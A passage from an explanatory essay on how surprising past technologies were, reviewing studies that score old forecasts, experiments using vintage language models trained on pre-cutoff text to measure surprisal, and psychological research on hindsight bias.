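Some of the statements were also easy to get right, such as the one that soldiers would make wide use of computers on the battlefield. Others contradicted each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on the ground or in the air. The researchers also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that a technology that was "possible, if sufficient progress is made" became one that would exist by 2020. This made some forecasters look more confident than they had been, which could count for or against them.

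Open Philanthropy points out that such scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting only what everybody already expects. If nobody asked ordinary educated people in 1995 about the same 81 statements, we cannot tell whether 76 percent shows unusual foresight.

### Three science fiction writers and a trip to the Moon

In 2022, Arb Research, a small research firm, tried to take difficulty into account when it scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had requested the study. He wanted people who were famous for entertaining fiction, not for having been right about the future. Arb searched only the writers' nonfiction, covering about a third of it with software and manual reading. Contractors then scored hundreds of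 predictions and rated how hard each had been, from already generally known to having no trend behind it.

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) concentrates on predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right, and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were often detailed and not obvious, but thought Heinlein's correct predictions were mostly vague or easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

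Karnofsky was answering people who had told him that nobody should take long-range claims about AI seriously, because past thinkers were so bad at predicting the future. He argued that the three writers had predicted casually and still did tolerably well, so more careful forecasts about AI deserve some attention. One reader objected that the claims about AI were far more dramatic than most of the predictions in the study. Another suspected that writers whose predictions aged badly would never have joined the Big Three, in which case choosing by fame might favour good forecasters after all.

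Readers also disputed individual scores. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that we would have space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong. A reader pointed out that Heinlein had written it eight years before Sputnik. Astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969, so on a literal reading the prediction was easily correct.

The researcher who collected the data replied that Heinlein meant travel for large numbers of people. Just before the prediction, Heinlein describes a couple whose Aunt Jane has invited them to visit her on the Moon. The wife doesn't want to be "shut up in an air-conditioned cave", but her husband answers that when she is as old and frail as Aunt Jane, with a bad heart, she will go to the Moon and like it. Ordinary people were not retiring to the Moon by 1999, so on this reading the prediction was wrong.

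The reader then checked the passage in his own copy of the book. He agreed that the context made it much more likely that Heinlein meant mass travel, though he thought Heinlein could still have argued that he meant any space travel at all. Arb kept its verdict, which seems right to me given the whole passage. But the sentence on its own supports the opposite verdict, and a scorer working from a list of quotations would have had only that sentence.

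The researcher and the reader never settled a dispute over another of Heinlein's predictions, that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D." (cash on delivery). The researcher took this to mean cheap trips for consumers, which did not happen. The reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready as soon as someone paid for it. Arb marked a third prediction, that a giant "electronic brain" would control all aircraft, as correct and then changed it to ambiguous, but the reader called it a complete miss. Heinlein himself wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built", which supports the reader.

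Missing dates also led to errors. Arb had recorded Asimov as predicting in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. When a reader asked why Asimov had been so rash, the researcher rechecked the passage and found no date more precise than the year 3000. Arb then moved the prediction to its list of predictions that can't be resolved yet.

Scorers can disagree even more about a whole career. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counts 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two, which together make 86 percent. A blogger who checked a Wikipedia list often cited in support of that figure put his accuracy at 7 percent. The same blogger gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, and found several other well-known futurists too vague to score. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by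 betting against other people's rash predictions, so his record shows good judgement about bets but would be a poor guide to which new technologies were coming.

The scoring rules explain much of the difference between the studies:

| Scored by | Forecasts | What counted as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process | Under half |
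| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Hines | The same 100 | Clearly happened by 2000 | 49% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 long-range forecasts on many subjects | Happened close to the predicted date | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | Existed somewhere, even as an experiment | 76–89% |
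| Karnofsky | Nonfiction by three science fiction writers | Scorers' reading of each prediction | About 50%, 50% and 35% |

### Possibility, dates and social effects

These studies support only part of the common impression that forecasters judge possibility well, dates worse and social effects worst.

In Mullins's sample, forecasters were wrong about whether something would happen roughly twice as often as they were wrong only about when. The sample has 152 forecasts that came true on time and 84 that came true at the wrong time. Adding the 12 she removed for missing by more than 23 years makes 96 timing errors, compared with 187 forecasts that had not come true at all. Comparing types of failure is more useful than comparing success rates, because every event that happens on time also counts as having happened, so forecasters are bound to score at least as well on possibility as on dates.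 The sample gives little support to the idea that dates were the main problem, though it includes population and economic forecasts, and the balance may be different for technology alone.

The studies also cast some doubt on the idea that forecasters usually expect things too soon. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. However, a forecast can be compared with an actual date only if the event has happened. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation, for example, is already overdue, but it isn't counted in the average error because it hasn't come true. Leaving out such cases makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

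There is little evidence on how well people predicted the social effects of technology. Wise compared predictions of these effects with predictions of the technology itself and found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects. The other studies mostly scored predictions about devices, or about subjects such as population that aren't effects of any one technology. Kott and Perconti found many forecasts about how armies would fight in 2020 and thought some were exceptionally good, but did not score them.

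There is better evidence that accuracy differed between fields. Albright's judges accepted about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications, and fewer than half in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's collection, statements about sensors, networks and other information technology scored an average of 87 percent, compared with 65 percent for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

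Albright argues that by 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more powerful for long enough that anyone could extend the trend. That may be right, although the cost of solar power had also long been falling, and specialists still failed to extend that trend. Being broad also helped many of the computing forecasts. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the best-rated predictions on Kahn and Wiener's list, and it would have come true whether businesses used a few central machines or put one on every desk.

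### Inventions that nobody predicted

All these scores begin with a list of predictions and ask how many came true. People who say that nobody saw the internet coming are asking about something else, which is how many important inventions had no prediction at all. The two measures are:

share of predictions that came true = correct predictions / (correct predictions + false predictions)

share of inventions foreseen = inventions predicted / (inventions predicted + inventions missed)

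Suppose a forecaster in 1967 predicted ten new devices by the year 2000, and eight of them arrived. Her predictions were 80 percent accurate. If forty important new devices arrived in that time, including her eight, she foresaw only 20 percent of them. She could have foreseen more by naming hundreds of devices, but many of those predictions would have been wrong, lowering her accuracy.

Mullins's review scores only the predictions that RAND's 1964 panel made, so the panel's failure to forecast the internet and mobile phones doesn't lower its score. The panel would have scored better, but been less useful, if it had left out every prediction it was unsure about.

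None of the studies in the table measured how many inventions forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap in their own work and describe it as common in research on technology forecasting. They consider it perhaps their study's most serious limitation, because an army can suffer a catastrophic surprise from a weapon it never thought to predict.

Measuring how often important inventions were predicted would mean listing the inventions that mattered by some date, without looking at old forecasts first, and then searching earlier documents for each one. Researchers would have to decide how closely a prediction must match, since a pocket telephone was an old idea by 1960 but one that runs other people's software was not. They would also have to decide whether one short story is enough or a panel of experts must have agreed. The collections of 1990s internet predictions don't provide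 this measurement, because they start from a technology already known to have succeeded.

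## Can past surprise be measured without asking anyone to remember it?

Researchers have begun to measure past surprise with vintage language models, which they train only on text written before a chosen date. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so it can score a description of an invention even if nobody at the time wrote a forecast about it. A vintage model's training text also leaves out later events, so knowledge of them can't distort the score. So far, though, the scores mostly reflect which years the training text covers and provide little evidence of which events people failed to expect.

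### How the method works

The AI researcher Owain Evans described the idea in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. He suggested testing how predictable special relativity or Shakespeare's plays would be to a model trained on what people had written before them. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date.
2. Collect text from before that date and remove anything later.
3. Train a new model on what is left.
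4. Have the model score short descriptions of events from before and after the cutoff.
5. Compare the average surprisal of the two groups.

Long descriptions have more surprisal than short ones, so researchers divide by length:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

One byte is roughly one letter of English, so an 80-letter description at 1.2 bits per byte has a surprisal of about 96 bits. An event that a forecaster gave a 1 percent chance has a surprisal of only 6.6 bits. The model's total is much higher because it covers every word of the description, and most of it comes from the writer's phrasing.

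An ordinary modern model would be no use for measuring past surprise, because it has read about the outcome. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a modern model on five pairs of scientific explanations, three from history and two made up, and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the known facts. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48 percent when they were disguised, about the same as guessing. It was still right every time about Einstein when the names were disguised, and there were only 60 trials in each condition, but overall the model seems to have recalled the answers instead of working them out.

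### What the first models found

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They measured its surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprisal rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They call this an early attempt and do not explain the shape of the curve.

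Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries and scored them with several models, including Llama 3.1, a modern one. The figures are in bits per byte:

| Model | Training text ends | Events before the cutoff | Events after it | Increase |
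|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

Llama's surprisal stays roughly flat across the three centuries before its cutoff, so events after 1913 are not simply harder to put into words. But it rises after 2023 by about as much as talkie's does after 1930. The size of Llama's rise is a rough estimate because only 38 events fall after its cutoff, but it suggests that a jump this large is normal for any events missing from a model's training text, whether or not people expected them.

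Luo and colleagues also included each event's year in the text they scored. Books from before 1913 seldom mention 1969, so the date alone would raise the surprisal of a Moon landing that year, even if people had confidently expected one. Both lists of events cover general history, and neither team gives a separate result for inventions.

These models are also poor substitutes for an informed person of the time. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about events from before 1913, its best version gave the right year and another correct detail for only 6.2 percent of them. The conversational version of talkie did so for 34.5 percent of events before its own cutoff. A model may give an event a low probability because it learned so little of what people already knew.

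In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) tested inventions directly by prompting their model, trained on text from 1800 to 1875, with words for later technology. For "airplane", it described something "quite useless in open air". For "computer", it described a diseased lung, and for "internet" it produced "the sea, and the sea is its great enemy". They read these answers as Victorian attempts to make sense of the unknown. In their account, the model linked "computer" to calculation, then to statistics of illness and death, and then to a lung.

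A simpler explanation is that the model continued an unfamiliar prompt with a kind of text common in its training data, since about 7 percent of its training documents were medical. If a made-up word produced equally evocative answers, we could learn nothing about computers from the answers for "computer". Luo and colleagues also found that, under their stricter scoring, this model recalled no events from before 1875 correctly.

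The Victorians also lacked the word "airplane", so the model's answer can't show whether they lacked the idea too. People had imagined flying machines for centuries, which is why Clarke put them in his expected column, yet Grigorian and Yaghoobian write that powered flight "was not yet conceivable" in 1875.

### Surprising scientific papers

The same kind of score can pick out recent scientific papers that experts find surprising. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used five modern models to score the abstracts of more than two million papers published soon after the models' training ended. The score was perplexity, which rises with the average surprisal per word. If that average is 3 bits, the perplexity is 2³ = 8, the same as if each word were one of eight equally likely options.

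Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity than other papers. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists nominated as surprising also had higher perplexity than those the panel considered unsurprising. Reviewers of high-perplexity papers used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" more often. But the link between perplexity and a paper's average review score was very weak, with a correlation as low as 0.03. In the humanities, by contrast, the least surprising work was the most celebrated.

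The lists and nominations are judgements made after the results were known, so they could contain some of the hindsight that the method is supposed to avoid. But months of hindsight are probably less of a problem than decades, and this is still the best evidence that a language model's score is related to what experts find surprising.

Zhang and Evans also replaced words in the abstracts with synonyms to check that they were not just measuring style. The scores moved by less than half a standard deviation. That is reassuring for modern papers, but the synonyms were modern too, so the test does not cover inventions whose names did not exist in the model's training text.

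### Later text gets in

Removing all later text has proved very difficult. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version has picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute this to misdated documents and to old books with modern introductions or footnotes. These leaks lower the surprisal of later events. They may partly explain talkie's curve, because text about the 1930s and 1940s would have lowered the scores for those decades and made the rise in the 1950s look steeper.

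Luo and colleagues traced two of their own leaks to library catalogues that date a series by its first volume. A series on American mineral resources that began in 1882 included a later volume on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789, included the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues scored the standard version of GPT-1900, which includes some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a page about a more strictly filtered version.

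Evans thinks no one can remove every trace of the future, because what people preserve depends on what they later care about. A library is more likely to keep a pamphlet about flying machines if someone goes on to build one. The surviving text would then make the invention look more expected than it was, even if every document were dated correctly.

### Missing records and new words

Even if no later text leaked into a model's training data, a rise in its surprisal after the cutoff would not show that people were surprised. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, measured surprisal with a model trained on 12,262 Classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840. The test text was a history, compiled decades later, that narrates events year by year from 1645 to 1911. Liu divided the model's surprisal by a modern model's to allow for passages that were hard for both. By this measure, events after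 1840 scored 38 percent higher than events up to 1820, while other modern models showed almost no rise.

But the scores were already rising steadily before 1840, and they passed the modern model's scores in the 1820s. The court chronicles that make up much of the training text for this period end in 1820. Liu then trained two smaller models and gave one of them the court records of later reigns. Events after 1840 scored 33 percent higher than events up to 1820 in the model without those records, and 16 percent higher in the model with them. The two models began to diverge in the 1820s, when the added records start. Liu concludes that the test measures how much of a year's record a model was trained on.

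This probably applies to the English models too. Talkie's surprisal would rise after 1930 even if people in 1930 had expected everything that followed, because its training data lacks the text reporting those events. Missing text would also explain why TypewriterLM's scores begin to rise shortly before 1913, since many books on a given decade are written after it ends. Surprisal is not very accurate even for finding where the training text stops. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), perplexity misdated the cutoffs of 13 models by 2.71 years on average.

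Unfamiliar wording makes a model's surprisal too high, the opposite error from a leak. In one standard test, a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues rewrote the test in the prose of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent. The scenes were much the same, but the new wording changed which answers the models picked as most likely.

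*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect when comparing the probabilities that various models assigned to genuine answers from texts of 1831 to 1930 and to false ones. On some kinds of question, modern models did worse than random guessing because the false answers sounded more modern. A vintage model could make the opposite mistake and give a low probability to an invention everyone expected, if the description uses a later name for it.

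### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare inventions with one another instead of comparing years. For each invention that arrived after the cutoff, researchers would write a description in words people used before it. The word "radar" dates from 1940, so for talkie they might write "an apparatus for finding distant ships by the echo of wireless waves". They would match each invention with others that seemed equally plausible but were never made, described at the same length and in the same style. If the model consistently gave the real inventions higher probabilities, the older text must have contained some sign of them.

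Tiny differences in the scores would matter. If two 80-byte descriptions score 1.20 and 1.25 bits per byte, their totals are 96 and 100 bits, so the model rates the first as 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. A single awkward word could produce a gap that large, so each invention would need several descriptions.

Old predictions are a good source of inventions that never came. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list includes both business use of computers and human hibernation, but a model's training text would have to end before 1967, and for most vintage models it ends by 1930, partly because later American text is often still under copyright. Wise's collection of predictions made between 1890 and 1940 would suit the existing models better. Researchers would need to reword the predictions in case a model had memorised the originals.

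They could also check that their descriptions were clear enough. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's download page, includes a modern twin with the same design and amount of training. The twin was trained on text about the real inventions, so it should clearly favour them. If it doesn't, the descriptions are probably too vague for the test to show anything.

Even then, the result would depend on whose writing survives. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, which may be a poor guide to what engineers or newspaper readers expected. Such a model also couldn't show what the builders of a secret machine expected unless their papers were in the training text.

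### Asking a model to invent

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 study that has a vintage model forecast inventions and scores the answers. Levine and colleagues propose a similar test, but report no results. They would check whether a model whose training data ends in 1930 could arrive at Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, or Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind the photocopier. Talkie may not be capable enough for this yet, judging by an experiment in which they showed it a few computer programs and asked for new ones. The only working programs it wrote were very simple, such as one that decoded a cipher by changing the plus sign in the encoding program to a minus.

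Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues come closer to a forecast in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026), though they don't use a vintage model. They trained a model on patents, treating the official code for each type of technology as a word. When two codes began to appear in similar contexts, inventors became more likely to combine those technologies for the first time, sometimes decades later. A company could use this to see which fields are drawing together, but not to predict what device will result.

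*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a test of whether a computer can propose research questions that scientists later pursue, with a pilot in astronomy. The system can look up only papers from before a cutoff date, but its model may have learned from later ones, a risk the paper notes but does not solve. *SciTBERT* (2026) addresses this problem with models for papers and patents whose training text and list of word fragments both come from before a cutoff date. These models classify and compare documents rather than write them, so they might help researchers find early signs of an invention but could not propose one.

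## How does memory change the surprise people felt?

People usually remember an outcome as more expected than they had judged it beforehand. Yet popular histories make past technology seem surprising, with many stories of executives who saw no market for computers and scientists who thought nobody would fly. This is partly because a strong feeling of surprise can have the reverse effect, making people remember an outcome as less expected than they had judged it. It is also because most people learn how surprising an old technology was from stories, and some of the best-known stories are false.

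### Two ways to test memory

Psychologists measure hindsight bias in two ways. In the memory design, people write down a forecast, find out what happened, and then try to recall what they wrote. In the hypothetical design, people who know the outcome estimate what they would have said without knowing it, and researchers compare their answers with those of people who don't know. The hypothetical design works even when nobody made a forecast, but it can't show that any particular person's memory has changed.

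In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probabilities of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence reporting a different outcome as the true one, so most of these groups read a false ending.

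Among English-speaking students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21 percent among those who read no ending and 38 percent among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all of them readers gave an outcome a higher chance when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading a false ending also raised the estimates, so the students cannot simply have been recognising what the facts had made likely.

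The endings also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, because people today know about the internet, they may see Murray Leinster's 1946 story about networked home computers as a warning that people should have noticed.

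Fischhoff then told a new group of students the endings but asked them to answer as if they had not known. They still rated the reported endings 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told. When he asked others to guess how the students without the endings had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People therefore overestimated what strangers could have foreseen almost as much as what they would have foreseen themselves. Anyone who judges a long-dead engineer for missing an invention's importance is likely to make the same mistake.

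### Recalling a forecast about Nixon

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, used the memory design with 116 students around President Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong or an agreement on a joint space programme. Some time after the trip, with no advance warning, they tried to reproduce those probabilities, then marked which events they believed had happened.

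About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent when they were asked after two weeks and 84 percent after several months. For events they believed had not happened, 57 percent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not clearly different from chance.

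Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical recalled answer for each original answer. With x as the original probability in percent, the lines are:

recalled probability = 54 + 0.37x, for events the student believed had happened

recalled probability = 7 + 0.63x, for events the student believed had not happened

| Original answer | Typical recalled answer if it happened | Typical recalled answer if it did not |
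|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 40% | 69% | 32% |
| 60% | 76% | 45% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% |

An event that a student had given a 10 percent chance carried 3.3 bits of surprise when it happened. If the student later recalled having said 58 percent, the remembered forecast implied only 0.8 bits. These figures are rough because the lines smooth over scattered results, some based on five or fewer answers. People who have forgotten an answer also tend to guess something less extreme, which would raise low numbers and lower high ones regardless of what had happened. But forgetting alone can't explain why students who gave the same original answer recalled such different numbers depending on what they thought had happened.

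The students had some large surprises. They reported that 10 percent of the events they had called impossible took place. But of the events they later remembered giving less than a 30 percent chance, very few had happened, so in hindsight their year seemed fairly predictable.

Fischhoff and Beyth explain why misremembering forecasts could make people worse at forecasting. Suppose someone gives an event a 30 percent chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later recalls having said 50 percent. She may resolve to prepare for anything with a 50 percent chance in future. She will then be unprepared again the next time an event she rates at 30 percent happens.

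The weak result for events that did not happen may also matter for technology. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people pay less attention to reports that something did not happen, and quote the historian E. H. Carr's remark that history mostly records what people did. If so, people should come to think they had expected the technologies that arrived, but stay surprised about the ones that never did. This would fit Kevin Kelly's view that people over-expected some inventions. But Nixon's trips were also famous for producing less than observers had hoped, so the students may have remembered those disappointments unusually well.

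### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't know it. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), called the effect small and reported a correlation of 0.17. That equals about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are closer than they look.

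Both studies found that almanac questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, produce an especially large bias. Guilbault and colleagues found a smaller bias for real events, case histories, and outcomes that were good or bad rather than neutral. New technologies are real events that people care about, so the average probably overstates the bias in memories of them.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the successful one, with 890 participants, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 431 Brazilians, and found no significant difference between those who knew it and those who did not. The pooled effect across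 all their comparisons was only 0.12.

A recent study of scientists also gives reason for caution. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) questioned 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies, recording their research questions and plans before seeing the results. If hindsight bias had made results look predictable to the researchers who hadn't preregistered, those who had should have reported more surprise. But preregistration and reported surprise were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). The study relied on researchers' own reports and did not assign anyone to preregister, so it is not a direct test of memory. Still, Blank and colleagues conclude, in a passage quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is.

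### "I said it", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

One reason for the mixed results may be that hindsight bias covers several different beliefs. Roese and Vohs divide it into three parts:

- Memory distortion: "I said it would happen." Researchers check this by comparing a recalled forecast with the original.
- Inevitability: "It had to happen." This is a belief about the world, and people can hold it about events they never thought about beforehand.
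- Foreseeability: "I knew it would happen." This is a belief about one's own ability to see what was coming.

A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, someone may think cheap computers and telephone lines made the internet inevitable, but also be sure they had no idea it was coming. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *On Being Wise After the Event*, cite a study of Leipzig's Olympic bid in which people saw the outcome as both inevitable and unforeseeable.

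Past outcomes seem inevitable mainly because people can explain them. According to Roese and Vohs, the easier an outcome is to explain, the more inevitable it seems. People who had to give two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten, because two reasons come easily and people mistake that ease for certainty. Almost anyone can give two reasons why the smartphone succeeded, so its success may seem more inevitable now than it did beforehand.

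How foreseeable an event seems in memory also depends on what people want to believe about themselves. Saying "I never could have seen it coming" after a failure protects the speaker from blame. Roese and Vohs suggest that people say this mostly about situations they controlled, while bystanders, who have no blame to avoid, prefer to think they saw it coming. By this reasoning, a manager whose company turned down an invention that later succeeded would remember its success as a surprise, while customers would remember it as obvious. Historians who rely on interviews with managers would then find more surprise than they would in the company's files.

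### When people remember too much surprise

Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, argued that hindsight bias can reverse. In three experiments, they exposed people to unexpected outcomes and then asked them to recall their earlier judgements. People remembered having expected the outcomes less than they really had.

Mark and Mellor, in *we don't expect it happened* (1994), denied that this was a reversal of hindsight bias. They objected, among other things, that the effect appeared in ratings of a product's quality, which are not the kind of judgement needed to support that claim. Someone who tries a new telephone and finds it excellent may recall having expected a worse one, but that doesn't mean they recall thinking that nobody would ever build it.

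In their 1996 reply, *"I knew it all along" under all conditions?*, Mazursky and Ofir made the more limited claim that people may admit a highly unexpected outcome surprised them. Hindsight bias would then disappear in some cases and reverse in others. The following year, in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?*, they proposed that this happens because people who feel very surprised take the feeling as a sign that the outcome was far from anything they had believed.

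Müller and Stahlberg (2007), in *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias*, turned this idea into a more detailed model. It applies when people can't simply retrieve their earlier forecast and have to reconstruct it. Surprise then affects the reconstruction in three ways:

1. People use the feeling as a direct clue. If the outcome startled them, they infer that their forecast must have been far from it, and if they felt nothing, they infer that it was close.
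2. Surprise makes them look for an explanation.
3. Surprise also biases that search, because it brings to mind facts that fit with being surprised, such as reasons why the outcome had seemed unlikely.

Roese and Vohs report that a surprising outcome can strengthen hindsight bias if people find a satisfying explanation for it. If they don't find one, the surprise and its effect on memory remain. This may be why an event can seem incredible when it happens and obvious ten years later, after journalists and historians have explained it.

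The evidence for the model is reasonable but not strong. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe three experiments by Müller and Stahlberg that supported it. In *Hindsight Bias Around the World* (2002), Pohl, Bender and Lachmann tested 225 people over the internet and then asked 55 others, in China and Germany, how surprising the answers were. Only the less surprising answers had produced hindsight bias. This fits the idea that surprise can cancel the bias, but the more surprising answers did not reverse it.

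Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, describe a clearer reversal. Yopchick and Kim asked people to judge a fictional battle from the viewpoint of someone who didn't know who had won. Some participants learned that one army had better discipline but had lost. They thought an uninformed person would give that army a better chance of winning than people told neither fact actually gave it. Surprise at the result could explain this, but participants may also have failed to ignore the army's discipline, which was a good reason to expect it to win.

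### The pandemic that nobody could have foreseen

In *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022) studied several kinds of hindsight belief about the pandemic. Between June and September 2020, they asked people in Canada and the United States to predict cases and deaths in six countries, and to say how foreseeable and how inevitable the pandemic had been. Eight to ten weeks later, they showed participants the current figures and asked them to recall their predictions.

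The 175 people in the final analysis showed ordinary hindsight bias, remembering their predictions as 0.60 standard deviations closer to the true figures than they had been. Yet the same people rated the pandemic itself as somewhat unforeseeable. On a scale from −3.5 (completely unforeseeable) to +3.5 (completely foreseeable), Canadians averaged about −1.0 and Americans about −1.1. Americans also thought the pandemic had been avoidable, while Canadians were close to neutral.

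People whose recalled numbers shifted the most were not significantly more likely to call the pandemic foreseeable. A second experiment asked new participants to guess how someone like them would have answered two months earlier, and it gave similar results.

The study by Giroux and colleagues has two weaknesses. Because of a programming error, participants saw the true figures for every question, which left no unanswered questions for comparison. The first survey also took place months after the pandemic had begun, so nobody knows how likely participants would have considered a pandemic in 2019. When they called the pandemic unforeseeable, they may have been remembering their ignorance accurately. The study shows that the same person can forget being wrong about the details and still remember the event as a shock, but it does not show that the shock was exaggerated.

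This partly resolves the puzzle about popular history. Someone could say that nobody saw the internet coming and, a minute later, remember their own guess about online shopping as more accurate than it was. Because the first statement is about people in general and the second is about the speaker's own guess, an interviewer who asks about only one will miss the other.

### Memories of technology

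A few experiments have studied technology directly. The Y2K fault was that older software storing years as two digits might mistake 2000 for 1900. Pease and colleagues (2003) compared how much trouble people expected before 2000 with how much they later remembered expecting. There were few serious failures, and people remembered expecting less trouble than they had actually predicted.

Unlike in the Nixon study, the bias here appeared for something that did not happen. Programmers had spent years repairing software before the deadline, so the quiet outcome does not show that people were wrong to expect trouble if nobody acted. But someone who wrongly remembers having been calm all along may conclude that there was never much to worry about.

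Verplanken and Pieters (1988) reported the opposite effect after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. People showed a reversed hindsight bias, recalling that they had thought such an accident less likely than they had said before it happened. Müller and Stahlberg's model would predict this difference, since an exploding reactor produces a strong feeling of surprise, unlike an uneventful New Year's Day. But two studies can't settle whether surprise explains the difference, because the events also differed in how frightening they were and in whether there was anyone to blame.

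Patent law depends on the kind of judgement that Fischhoff's students found hard. In the United States, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a skilled person at the time, so jurors must imagine not knowing about an invention that lawyers have just explained to them. In an experiment by Mandel (2006), mock jurors who knew about the invention were much more likely to call it obvious than those who had seen only the problem it solved. Fischhoff's review of the field, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), lists patent evaluation and historical analysis among activities the bias affects. It adds that warning people about the bias does not discernibly reduce it, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might.

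Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently can reduce hindsight bias, according to Roese and Vohs. It did so among doctors reviewing a diagnosis, though it can backfire if people have to think of so many alternatives that they find it difficult. A historian could do something similar by asking, from the standpoint of 1970, why the Picturephone might have succeeded and the mobile phone might have failed.

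### From weeks to decades

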